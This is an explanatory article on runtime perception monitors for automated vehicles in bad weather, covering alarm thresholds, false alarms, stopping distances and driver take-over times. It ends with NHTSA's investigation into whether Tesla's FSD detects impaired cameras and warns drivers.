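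*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on monitoring the segmentation of surgical images, offers a way to measure this weakness. It uses six types of distortion, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. The researchers train the monitor on five types and test it on the sixth. They also test a monitor trained only on clean images. In driving, the same procedure would show how much accuracy a monitor keeps under a distortion its developers did not think of, at least when distortions occur one at a time. Real weather would need a separate test, for instance one that leaves all snow images out of training and uses them only for testing.

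## From an estimate to a safe action: limits, false alarms and time

Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) into thickening fog, and its monitor predicts an mIoU of 63% for the current frame. This estimate affects safety only if the vehicle acts on it. The software has to compare it with a limit, decide whether one low value is enough to act on, and choose whether to continue, slow down, rely on other sensors, ask a driver to take over or stop. A mistake in any of these steps can make an accurate estimate useless.

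### What the limit should measure

mIoU is a weak basis for the limit because it counts pixels, and distant people cover few of them. Take an invented image of 2 million pixels and ten classes, which the network segments perfectly apart from one error. The people in the image cover 40,000 pixels. Most of them are on the pavement nearby, and one, covering 800 pixels, is far ahead in the car's lane.

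| Error | mIoU | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses the person in the lane | 99.8% | Possibly a fatal crash |
| It misses the same person, with nobody else in the image | 90.0% | Possibly a fatal crash |
| It labels 60,000 pixels of grass as bushes, next to 300,000 pixels of real bushes | 88.3% | None |

The harmless error lowers the score the most. Missing the person lowers it by 0.2 or 10 points, depending on how many bystanders there are. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) warns that mIoU pooled over a dataset favours large objects, and recommends finer-grained versions that reduce this bias. The example already uses a per-image score, so scoring each image separately does not by itself solve the problem.

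Other measures weight errors by their possible consequences. *IDD-AW* (2023), a collection of driving scenes in bad weather, introduces a "safe mIoU" that penalises errors in classes such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs. On some images, the safe mIoU is more than 20% lower than the ordinary mIoU.

*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) proposes a safety check that depends on where the misclassified pixels are. With the paper's example camera, one pixel covers less than a centimetre of an object 50 metres away, so a single wrong pixel rarely matters. The check ignores errors outside a critical region, such as the car's immediate path, and errors along the edges of objects, where the planning software can keep a safety margin. It then slides a square window over the image and reports "unsafe" if the share of wrong pixels in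 any window exceeds a limit. With a limit of 20%, eight wrong pixels in a 5 × 5 window (32%) are too many, but eight scattered across the image are acceptable.

For object detection, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) analyses a KITTI scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections. Its precision is 100% and its recall 55.6%, but its safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit and kill. *EPSM* (2025) combines how necessary it is to perceive an object with how severe a collision would be. It places a critical zone around each pedestrian, with a diameter of eight times the person's speed, or 12 metres for someone walking at 1.5 m/s. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) develops the same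 idea with more attention to how unpredictably pedestrians and cyclists move.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. For a missed object they calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If the object moves at a constant speed,

braking needed = closing speed² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

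A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs to brake at 3.2 m/s² if it detects the vehicle at 40 metres, and at 7.3 m/s² if it doesn't detect it until 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues class anything under 2 m/s² as safe and anything over 6 m/s² as imminent danger. For a phantom object, they calculate how much speed the car would lose. One phantom that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

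Across three detection systems and two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. Even the critical group contains many harmless errors. The calculation ignores lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical in nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path.

These measures need ground truth, so a vehicle cannot calculate them on the road. But a developer could train a monitor to predict them instead of mIoU. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar monitor, which predicts whether a planned path will lead to a collision. In simulated scenes designed to provoke crashes, braking to a standstill whenever the predicted risk was high cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%.

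When the monitor was set to catch half of all collisions, 95.0% of its alarms were correct in the simulation, but only 46.5% to 63.1% were correct on real recordings, depending on the planner. About half of the simulated samples led to a collision, which makes an alarm much more likely to be correct than if fewer had.

### How prediction error moves the limit

This example still uses mIoU because its prediction errors are the best documented. Suppose safe operation needs a true mIoU of at least 60%, and predictions have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points, too high as often as too low. When the monitor predicts 60%, the true value is then below 60% half the time. The minimum predicted mIoU therefore has to be set above 60%, but a higher minimum excludes more frames. The table assumes normally distributed errors, and predictions that average 75% with a standard deviation of 10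 points.

| Limit for the predicted mIoU | Chance that the true value is below 60%, for a frame at the limit | Frames that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 93% |
| 70% | 16% | 69% |
| 76.4% | 5% | 44% |
| 80% | 2% | 31% |

At the 5% level, the system would be unavailable for more than half of the frames. If the typical error were 5 points, a limit of 68.2% would give the same protection and let 75% of frames pass.

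The problem is worse with measured values. The reconstruction method of Bär and colleagues had a root mean square error of 13.18 points on Cityscapes, which would put the limit at about 82%. Their segmentation network averaged an mIoU of only 61.4% per image on clean test images, so a car using these methods would hardly ever be allowed to drive itself. Either the driving task would have to tolerate a much lower mIoU, or the prediction would have to be far more accurate.

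### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

A manufacturer can avoid predicting the accuracy of each frame by adjusting the detector to the weather. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold reduces the number of missed objects but lets more false boxes through. In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues chose this threshold separately for each condition, using conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the expected share of missed objects:

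1. Collect n labelled images of one condition, such as fog.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of objects missed in each image, and average these shares.
3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted share of missed objects. The added 1 stands for the next image, as if the detector were going to miss everything in it. If α is 20%, the average share missed may be up to 19.2% with 100 images and 11.1% with nine. With four images, the detector must not miss anything. The bound is a finite-sample one: it holds for the number of images actually collected, whatever the detector and however its errors are distributed.

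Taylor and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv8x without retraining it. They used DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, and set α to 20%. With a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in all four conditions and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. With a single threshold for all four, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog.

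Staying within 20% meant accepting many more false boxes on the night images of BDD100K, between 43 and 117 per image. At ten frames a second, 117 per image is 1,170 a second. Tracking software could discard many of them, but a planner could not brake for the rest.

This detector cannot meet a much stricter bound, such as 10%, because it misses 11% to 18% of objects even at the lowest threshold. Knowing that a vehicle may miss one in five objects is not enough to show that it is safe, even if many of those objects are far away or irrelevant.

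The bound also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images. The bound covers only the average over such images. If a detector misses 5% of objects in light fog and 35% in dense fog, and the calibration images contain equal amounts of both, the average is 20% and the bound holds, but a car that spends an hour in dense fog still misses 35% of objects.

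If the vehicle misidentifies the weather, it applies the wrong threshold and the bound no longer holds. The camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog. The vehicle also has no threshold for conditions without calibration images, such as smoke.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a rule that needs no weather label. Their second model estimates the probability p that a box contains a real object, and the developer chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ × p. The system should therefore keep the box if

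p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the rule keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. It works only if the probabilities are right, and in fog they were too low, since 17% of the boxes rated at about 9.1% were real. The rule does not yet have a bound on missed objects, but Taylor and colleagues plan to add one.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether uncertainty thresholds for LiDAR detectors still work when conditions change. A threshold chosen in clear weather to keep false objects below 10% of accepted detections resulted in 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. The uncertainty score's AUROC did not fall (0.844 in clear weather, 0.856 in rain), so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Thresholds chosen for near objects could fail in the same way on distant ones. When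 the limit was 1%, some transferred thresholds still met it, but they rejected at least 71% of the correct detections.

These results treat every frame as independent, but successive frames are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive. By their formula, confirming a 1% limit takes at least 368 independent recordings with no false detections. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, and each test used only 9 to 12 recordings in rain.

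### Limits based on predicted performance

A weather threshold is the same for every road, but fog may matter little on a street with a few large, close vehicles and a lot at a wide junction. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) presents ALONSO, a two-stage method that predicts whether a particular detector will work on a particular view in a given mixture of fog, low light and rain.

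The first finds a detector's limits on a fixed set of scenes. Software adds artificial fog, low light and rain to labelled KITTI images, each at nine strengths, giving 9³ = 729 combinations. At full fog strength, only 5% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera. A combination passes if the detector's F1 score for vehicles, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.65.

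Testing all 729 combinations would be slow, so ALONSO tests a few and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the values in between and how uncertain they are. It then tests the combination whose result should most reduce the doubt about which other combinations pass or fail. It stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most 5% of the true passes and at most 5% of the true failures.

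Each detector had its own limits. YOLO11s had the highest F1 on clear images, 0.782, but was the only one of three detectors to fail at medium fog and full darkness. Using another detector's limits raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.95% to 34.5%. A rule such as "no automated driving in dense fog" therefore cannot suit every vehicle, and a manufacturer has to recheck it whenever the detector changes.

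In the second stage, ALONSO uses a clear image of a new view to predict the F1 for all 729 combinations, based on measured results from similar-looking views on the same route. The route must already have reference images.

| | No test on the new view | Four tests on the new view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 77.76% | 81.95% |
| Failures wrongly passed | 22.19% | 16.08% |
| Passes wrongly rejected | 31.32% | 27.00% |

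Using the average result for the whole route gave 66.00% correct decisions, so the clear image helps. But even after four tests, about one failure in six would go unnoticed. The four tests also need labelled images, so the manufacturer would have to run them before the drive.

Li and colleagues leave open whether the predictions hold in natural weather on new routes. The pass mark has a weakness similar to mIoU's. A detector that finds two of three cars and reports nothing false has an F1 of 0.8, so it passes even if the missed car is directly ahead. The test also leaves out pedestrians.

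Weather-based limits are easier to justify to an approval authority because they come with a bound and anyone can check the rule. Limits based on predicted performance account for differences between views and between detectors, but have no comparable guarantee. With ALONSO, the car still has to identify the weather, because it must know how dense the fog is before it can look up the prediction. Only an estimate from the current frame, such as reconstruction error or a trained monitor, avoids that step.

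A cautious design could combine the two approaches by letting a performance estimate tighten the weather limit but never relax it. An overly optimistic estimate would then do no more harm than having no estimate. This would reduce availability, because the vehicle would slow down or stop whenever either limit required it.

### False alarms per hour and the cost of waiting

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good frames would raise 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. At the same frame rate, TRIM, a published LiDAR monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, would wrongly flag about 23,000 good frames an hour when set to catch 90% of failures.

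Smoothing reduces the number of alarms, for instance by raising one only after several flagged frames in a row. How much it helps depends on whether false flags occur at random or in clusters. The table starts from the 360 flagged frames and compares random flags with flags that are followed by another flag half the time.

| Flags required in a row | Alarms per hour, random flags | Alarms per hour, clustered flags | Added delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
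|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 180 | None | None |
| 2 | 3.6 | 90 | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 45 | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 5 | Almost none | 11 | 0.4 s | 12 m |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.4 | 0.9 s | 27 m |

The clustered column is more realistic, since successive frames show nearly the same scene. The delays are minimums because they assume that the monitor flags every bad frame. If it flags only half of them, at random, getting five flags in a row takes 62 frames on average, which is 6.2 seconds, or 186 metres at 30 m/s.

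A test in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) shows that reducing false alarms can mean missing more real problems. Its monitor checks whether a driving model's planned path matches the model's written reasoning. Requiring two flags in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Requiring three in a row lowered the share caught to 44%, and the share of correct alarms did not rise further. The test had only 25 mismatches.

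More elaborate smoothing estimates the camera's state over time. *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (Roy, Aggarwal and Yin, 2026) uses blur, brightness and blocked areas to estimate whether a camera is normal, degrading, faulty or recovering. This raised fault detection accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with judging each frame separately, with a lag of 3 to 6 frames. The system also changed its settings less often in fog, darkness and dirt, but more often in rain, because the smoothing made the brief flicker of droplets look like a lasting fault. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on the kind of distortion.

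Roy and colleagues also compared a fixed waiting time with one that adapts to the faults. When the fault rate varied, the adaptive version reacted after 1.6 frames and the fixed one after 6.6, but the adaptive version switched about 30% more often. At ten frames a second, the five-frame difference is half a second, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres.

Using two limits also keeps a car from repeatedly braking and accelerating when the estimate hovers around one of them. For example, the car might slow down when the predicted mIoU falls below 65% and speed up again only when it exceeds 75%.

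A low false-alarm rate per frame can also add up over a trip. If 1% of frames are falsely flagged at random, the chance of at least one false alarm in 400 frames (40 seconds) is 98%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead limits the probability of any false alarm during an episode of up to 400 steps. The method monitors a learned safety condition for a controller, but perception alarms have the same problem. By default, it makes less than 2% of the permitted false-alarm probability available at the start and about 14% by halfway. This prevents most early false alarms, but a real problem near the start needs stronger evidence to trigger an alarm.

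Predicting failures ahead of time could offset part of the delay. Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of TRIM to predict whether the detector would miss an object later. The AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. Some of this predictive ability may only reflect misses that last several seconds, and the monitor is weak even for the current frame.

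### How much time fog leaves

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus its braking distance, speed² / (2 × deceleration). At 30 m/s, with one second between detecting an obstacle and braking and a deceleration of 6 m/s², this is 30 + 75 = 105 metres. If fog has cut the detection range to 60 metres, the car covers half of that distance before the brakes act and hits a stationary obstacle at about 23 m/s (84 km/h). A warning at that point is too late, because to stop within 60 metres the car must already be travelling at no more than 21.5 m/s (77 km/h).

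Fog often comes with a wet road. Vassilev and colleagues give friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. A coefficient of 0.4 allows braking at about 4 m/s². Braking also starts later if the software waits for several frames to confirm that an obstacle is real.

| Braking | Delay | Stopping distance from 30 m/s | Safe speed with a 60 m range |
|---|---|---|---|
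| 6 m/s² | 1 s | 105 m | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) |
| 6 m/s² | 1.5 s | 120 m | 19.3 m/s (70 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 1 s | 142.5 m | 18.3 m/s (66 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 1.5 s | 157.5 m | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |

Slowing down also takes time. With a one-second delay and gentle braking at 2 m/s², a car needs 5.3 seconds and about 140 metres to go from 30 to 21.5 m/s. The system must therefore detect the degradation before an obstacle appears. In the first row of the table, it should begin to slow down when the range falls below 105 metres, because 30 m/s is no longer safe at shorter ranges.

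This is a problem for monitors that learn to recognise missed objects. On an empty road in fog there is nothing to miss, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would stay silent, although the car needs to slow down. An estimate of how far the network can currently see would be more useful than either a count of misses or mIoU, because the vehicle can convert metres directly into a safe speed. (UN Regulation 157 links maximum speed to detection range for the same reason.)

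### What each response needs

The vehicle can choose a response only if its conditions are met, and most responses depend on some perception that still works.

| Response | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Continue | An estimate above the limit, and evidence that such estimates are rarely too high |
| Slow down | Perception that still works at short range, and enough warning to brake gently |
| Rely on other sensors | Knowledge of which sensor is impaired, and another that can detect the objects that matter |
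| Transition demand | An available driver, and perception that lasts until the driver has taken over |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Enough perception to stop without hitting anything, and a reasonably safe place to stop |

Slowing down suits gradual degradation best. A false alarm then has fairly minor consequences, since the car loses a little time but does not stop in traffic. *VLM-CASE* (2026) also describes a way to adjust the distance to the car ahead. The method calculates the minimum gap from both cars' speeds and braking, using the friction of the current road surface, then adds a margin that grows with speed and with loss of visibility. This margin stays small when the loss is moderate and nears its full size when the loss is severe.

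The car can keep driving on its other sensors only if they are adequate for the conditions. A radar that detects cars in snow but misses pedestrians may be enough on a motorway, though not in a town. Even with adequate sensors, the car should usually slow down because it has lost its redundancy.

Stopping is the last resort, and it carries risks. A car that stops in its lane in dense fog is an obstacle for the drivers behind it, who cannot see far either. If the alarm was false, the stop has created this danger unnecessarily.

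Aslam and colleagues' design adds a control centre for problems the vehicle cannot solve. A human operator sees the camera and LiDAR data and can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. However, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles do not allow remote driving. An operator who sees only a foggy camera image may also have no more information than the vehicle.

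### How long a driver takes to respond

At Level 3, the system can hand control back to a driver who may have been reading or watching a film. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these transitions and defines take-over time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one meta-analysis in the review, covering 520 cases, the mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and 594 metres in 19.79 seconds.

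The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed for the average would leave many people too little time. Dense traffic also slows drivers. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Reports on real vehicles from four manufacturers give shorter mean times, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over directly.

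Take-over time also measures only when the driver begins to act. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research showing that this time alone does not indicate whether the take-over was safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. A driver who looks up from a book into dense fog may be steering within three seconds without knowing where the other cars are.

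Asking the driver to take over much earlier is not always better. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the time is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review recommends adapting the time to the situation by predicting how long the individual driver will need and adding a buffer.

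A transition demand therefore suits degradation that the system can predict well in advance, such as nightfall or slowly thickening fog. If spray from a lorry blinds the camera within half a second, the vehicle has to rely on its remaining sensors for the next several seconds, whether or not a driver is available.

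## Degradation detection in vehicles on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

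The case is relevant to highly automated driving because Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles need the same ability and have no supervising driver to compensate if they lack it. The comparison is imperfect because many of these vehicles also have LiDAR and radar, so they still have more information than FSD does when a camera is blinded.

### From radar to a software check

Tesla's cars once combined cameras with a forward-facing radar. Tesla began removing the radar in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). When it switched to cameras alone, Tesla developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed NHTSA's preliminary evaluation. As a perception monitor, the software must recognise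 when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* gives the location as Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA gives these two dates together but does not state that the crash prompted the update.

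The investigation has since expanded, and its subject has changed. The table's first column comes from NHTSA's October 2024 opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), and the second comes from the March 2026 document that succeeded it, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
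| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents under review |
| People killed or injured | 1 killed, 1 injured | 1 killed, 1 injured |
| Suspected problem | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The system does not detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The last row matters most here. In 2024 NHTSA asked in general terms whether FSD copes with poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was a lack of confidence awareness, although NHTSA does not use that term. A car that drove badly in fog could still avoid the newer concern if it recognised the problem early and told the driver.

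### What NHTSA has observed and what it suspects

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. Its documents refer to an "alleged defect" and to data that "raise concerns". According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

NHTSA is more definite about the individual crashes it reviewed, in which the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's broader concern, based on this evidence, is that the degradation detection system fails in glare and airborne obscurants "both as originally deployed and later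 updated".

The weak point of the evidence so far is the inference from crashes to the whole fleet. Suppose FSD cars encountered glare, fog or dust a million times and the system warned the driver in time in all but 100 cases. Crash reports drawn from those 100 cases would look much like reports from a system that never warned anyone. To distinguish the two systems, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars drove in such conditions and how often the warning worked. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give a crash rate but not one specific to fog.

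The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints for the engineering analysis, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a driver who receives no warning and has no crash may never learn that the cameras were impaired.

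NHTSA's definitions also limit the count to conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", and a footnote gives general rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may clear. A miss on an ordinary dark road might therefore fall outside the investigation, although detectors can lose more accuracy in the dark than in fog. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included crashes if FSD had been engaged at any time in the last 30 seconds, but the 2026 request shortened this to 15 seconds, which would exclude a crash where FSD handed over 20 seconds before impact.

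### Tesla's answer: the driver, the update and photon counting

Tesla has defended itself to regulators and in court by arguing that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which concerns a separate investigation of FSD. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* describes the same position in covering the visibility case.

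This describes Level 2 accurately but does not fully answer the concern. A driver watching the road may not know that the system has stopped detecting a car the driver can still see. NHTSA infers from the circumstances of the nine crashes that the drivers may not have known that FSD had exceeded its abilities or that they needed to intervene.

Tesla's public statements could add to such confusion. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla states that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk writes that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

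Tesla told NHTSA that, by its own analysis, its update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. This suggests that the update would probably have changed nothing in the other six. Even in the three, "affected" could mean only that an alert would have come earlier, which might not have prevented the crash. Nine cases are also too few to estimate how much the update helps in general. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the share affected could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 70%. In March 2026, 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it.

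Tesla made its most ambitious claim on an earnings call in April 2025, when it described a breakthrough called "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA's summary, this "eliminates the degradation" that glare causes in the cameras. NHTSA has asked for a technical description. A camera normally converts its sensor's readings into a picture suited to human eyes, which can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. Tesla's name for the method suggests that its networks use the unconverted readings.

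If so, the method could recover detail around a low sun that the conversion would have removed, but not where the sensor itself has reached its maximum. It would also do little for fog and dust, which scatter the light from an object before it reaches the camera.

Photon counting could also affect the monitor, since one trained on converted images may misjudge raw readings, just as other monitors lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the alarm thresholds because of photon counting.

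### What the regulator wants to measure

The July letter contains 24 requests, and several of them ask for the quantities an engineer would need to judge any perception monitor.

| What NHTSA asks for | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Time from the first appearance of an obscured view to its recognition, from there to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement | How much time the driver has left |
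| The confidence value at which each alert triggers | How Tesla balances missed alarms against false ones |
| Counts of true and false alarms, and of correct and incorrect silence | The missed-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate |
| The number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Whether these rates apply to the conditions of the crashes |
| Maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How fast the car can safely drive |
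| Conditions the system cannot recognise | Where drivers should expect no warning at all |

If the system takes one second to recognise the problem and half a second to issue the alert, and the driver then needs 2.72 seconds to take over (the mean in the review by Liang and colleagues), a car at 30 m/s travels about 127 metres before anyone brakes. An alert issued immediately before a crash is useless in practice, even if the manufacturer counts it as a correct detection in its statistics.

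The distances correspond to the detection range that UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to check continuously. The United States has no equivalent rule for FSD. If Tesla has never measured these distances, the letter requires it to describe how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions and explain why.

In its letter, NHTSA names two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the training, validation and test data of both, so they are presumably trained monitors. It is unclear what Tesla trained them to recognise. If the training labels describe conditions such as fog and glare, the monitors estimate how bad the image is and may not detect that the network has lost the car in front. If the labels mark objects the network missed, the monitors would have nothing to report on an empty road in fog.

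Alarm counts will also need careful reading, because they depend on the mix of images in the test. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 degraded and 1,000 clear images, a monitor flags 900 of the degraded ones and 20 of the clear ones, so about 98% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of images on the road are degraded, the same monitor would flag 900 degraded and 1,980 clear images out of every 100,000, and only about 31% of its alarms would be correct. NHTSA therefore needs the composition of the data as well as the alarm counts.

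NHTSA also asks whether Tesla accepted more missed alarms in exchange for fewer false ones. It requests a list of every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and asks how each one affected the missed-alarm rate. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on the day the agency sent the letter, it closed a separate evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The two decisions are consistent with the view that missed alarms are the more serious error, though NHTSA has not linked the decisions.

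### A quieter warning

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The reasons are not public, and NHTSA has asked for any studies of how the change affects safety and the driver's ability to respond.

One possible argument for the change is that drivers learn to ignore a red warning with a chime if most alerts are false or concern mild degradation. But drivers notice a silent yellow message only if they happen to look at the screen, and a driver supervising properly is looking at the road. A chime would reach both careful and distracted drivers. The change cannot explain the fatal crash, which happened the year before.

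In its first letter, in November 2024, NHTSA had already asked Tesla how each warning conveys the system's confidence in its ability to drive. In both letters, NHTSA also asked Tesla to count the alerts before each crash in three groups: visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver does not see. The third group could help distinguish two failures. If a car's log contains only hidden alerts, the software detected the degradation but was designed not to inform the driver. If the log is empty, the software failed to detect the degradation.

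### Would radar have helped?

Musk said Tesla turned the radar off because vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's camera-only approach, has published messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but added that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, and reports that Tesla's own engineers had warned against removing the radar.

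Musk's argument has some support from research. A poor radar could presumably make a good camera less accurate, much as an obscured camera lowered the accuracy of the other sensors in tests by Park and colleagues. But they recovered the lost accuracy by estimating the camera's reliability, without removing it.

Radar detected cars far better than pedestrians in the tests by Leitgeb and colleagues. It might therefore have helped in those of the nine crashes where FSD lost a vehicle ahead, especially a moving one, but it would have been much less likely to save the pedestrian in Arizona.

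Tesla may have studied the question itself. In response to the first information request, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to the changes in degradation detection, and has asked for the underlying test records and all internal communications about it. Electrek argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public and Electrek is guessing from the title.

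### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The extension to 23 September covered requests about photon counting, the radar document, the details of each crash, the alert thresholds and the reduction of false alarms, among others. Answers about the time intervals, the detection distances, the alarm counts of the two monitors and the reasons for the quieter alert were still due in August.

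As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to be open, with no known recall or published answers from Tesla. Eighteen months from the start of the engineering analysis would be September 2027.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so no driver can step in. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The audit does not cover how a Cybercab detects that its cameras are impaired, or whether it uses the same degradation detection as FSD.

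### Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles

Manufacturers of more highly automated vehicles describe mostly in general terms how their vehicles handle bad weather. Germany's approval authority accepted Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system for motorways, under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021. Besides cameras, radar and LiDAR, the system has a moisture sensor in the wheel arch that detects a wet road. Mercedes-Benz specified daylight and clear weather as conditions for using the American version. When Drive Pilot reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it brakes to a standstill with the hazard lights on.

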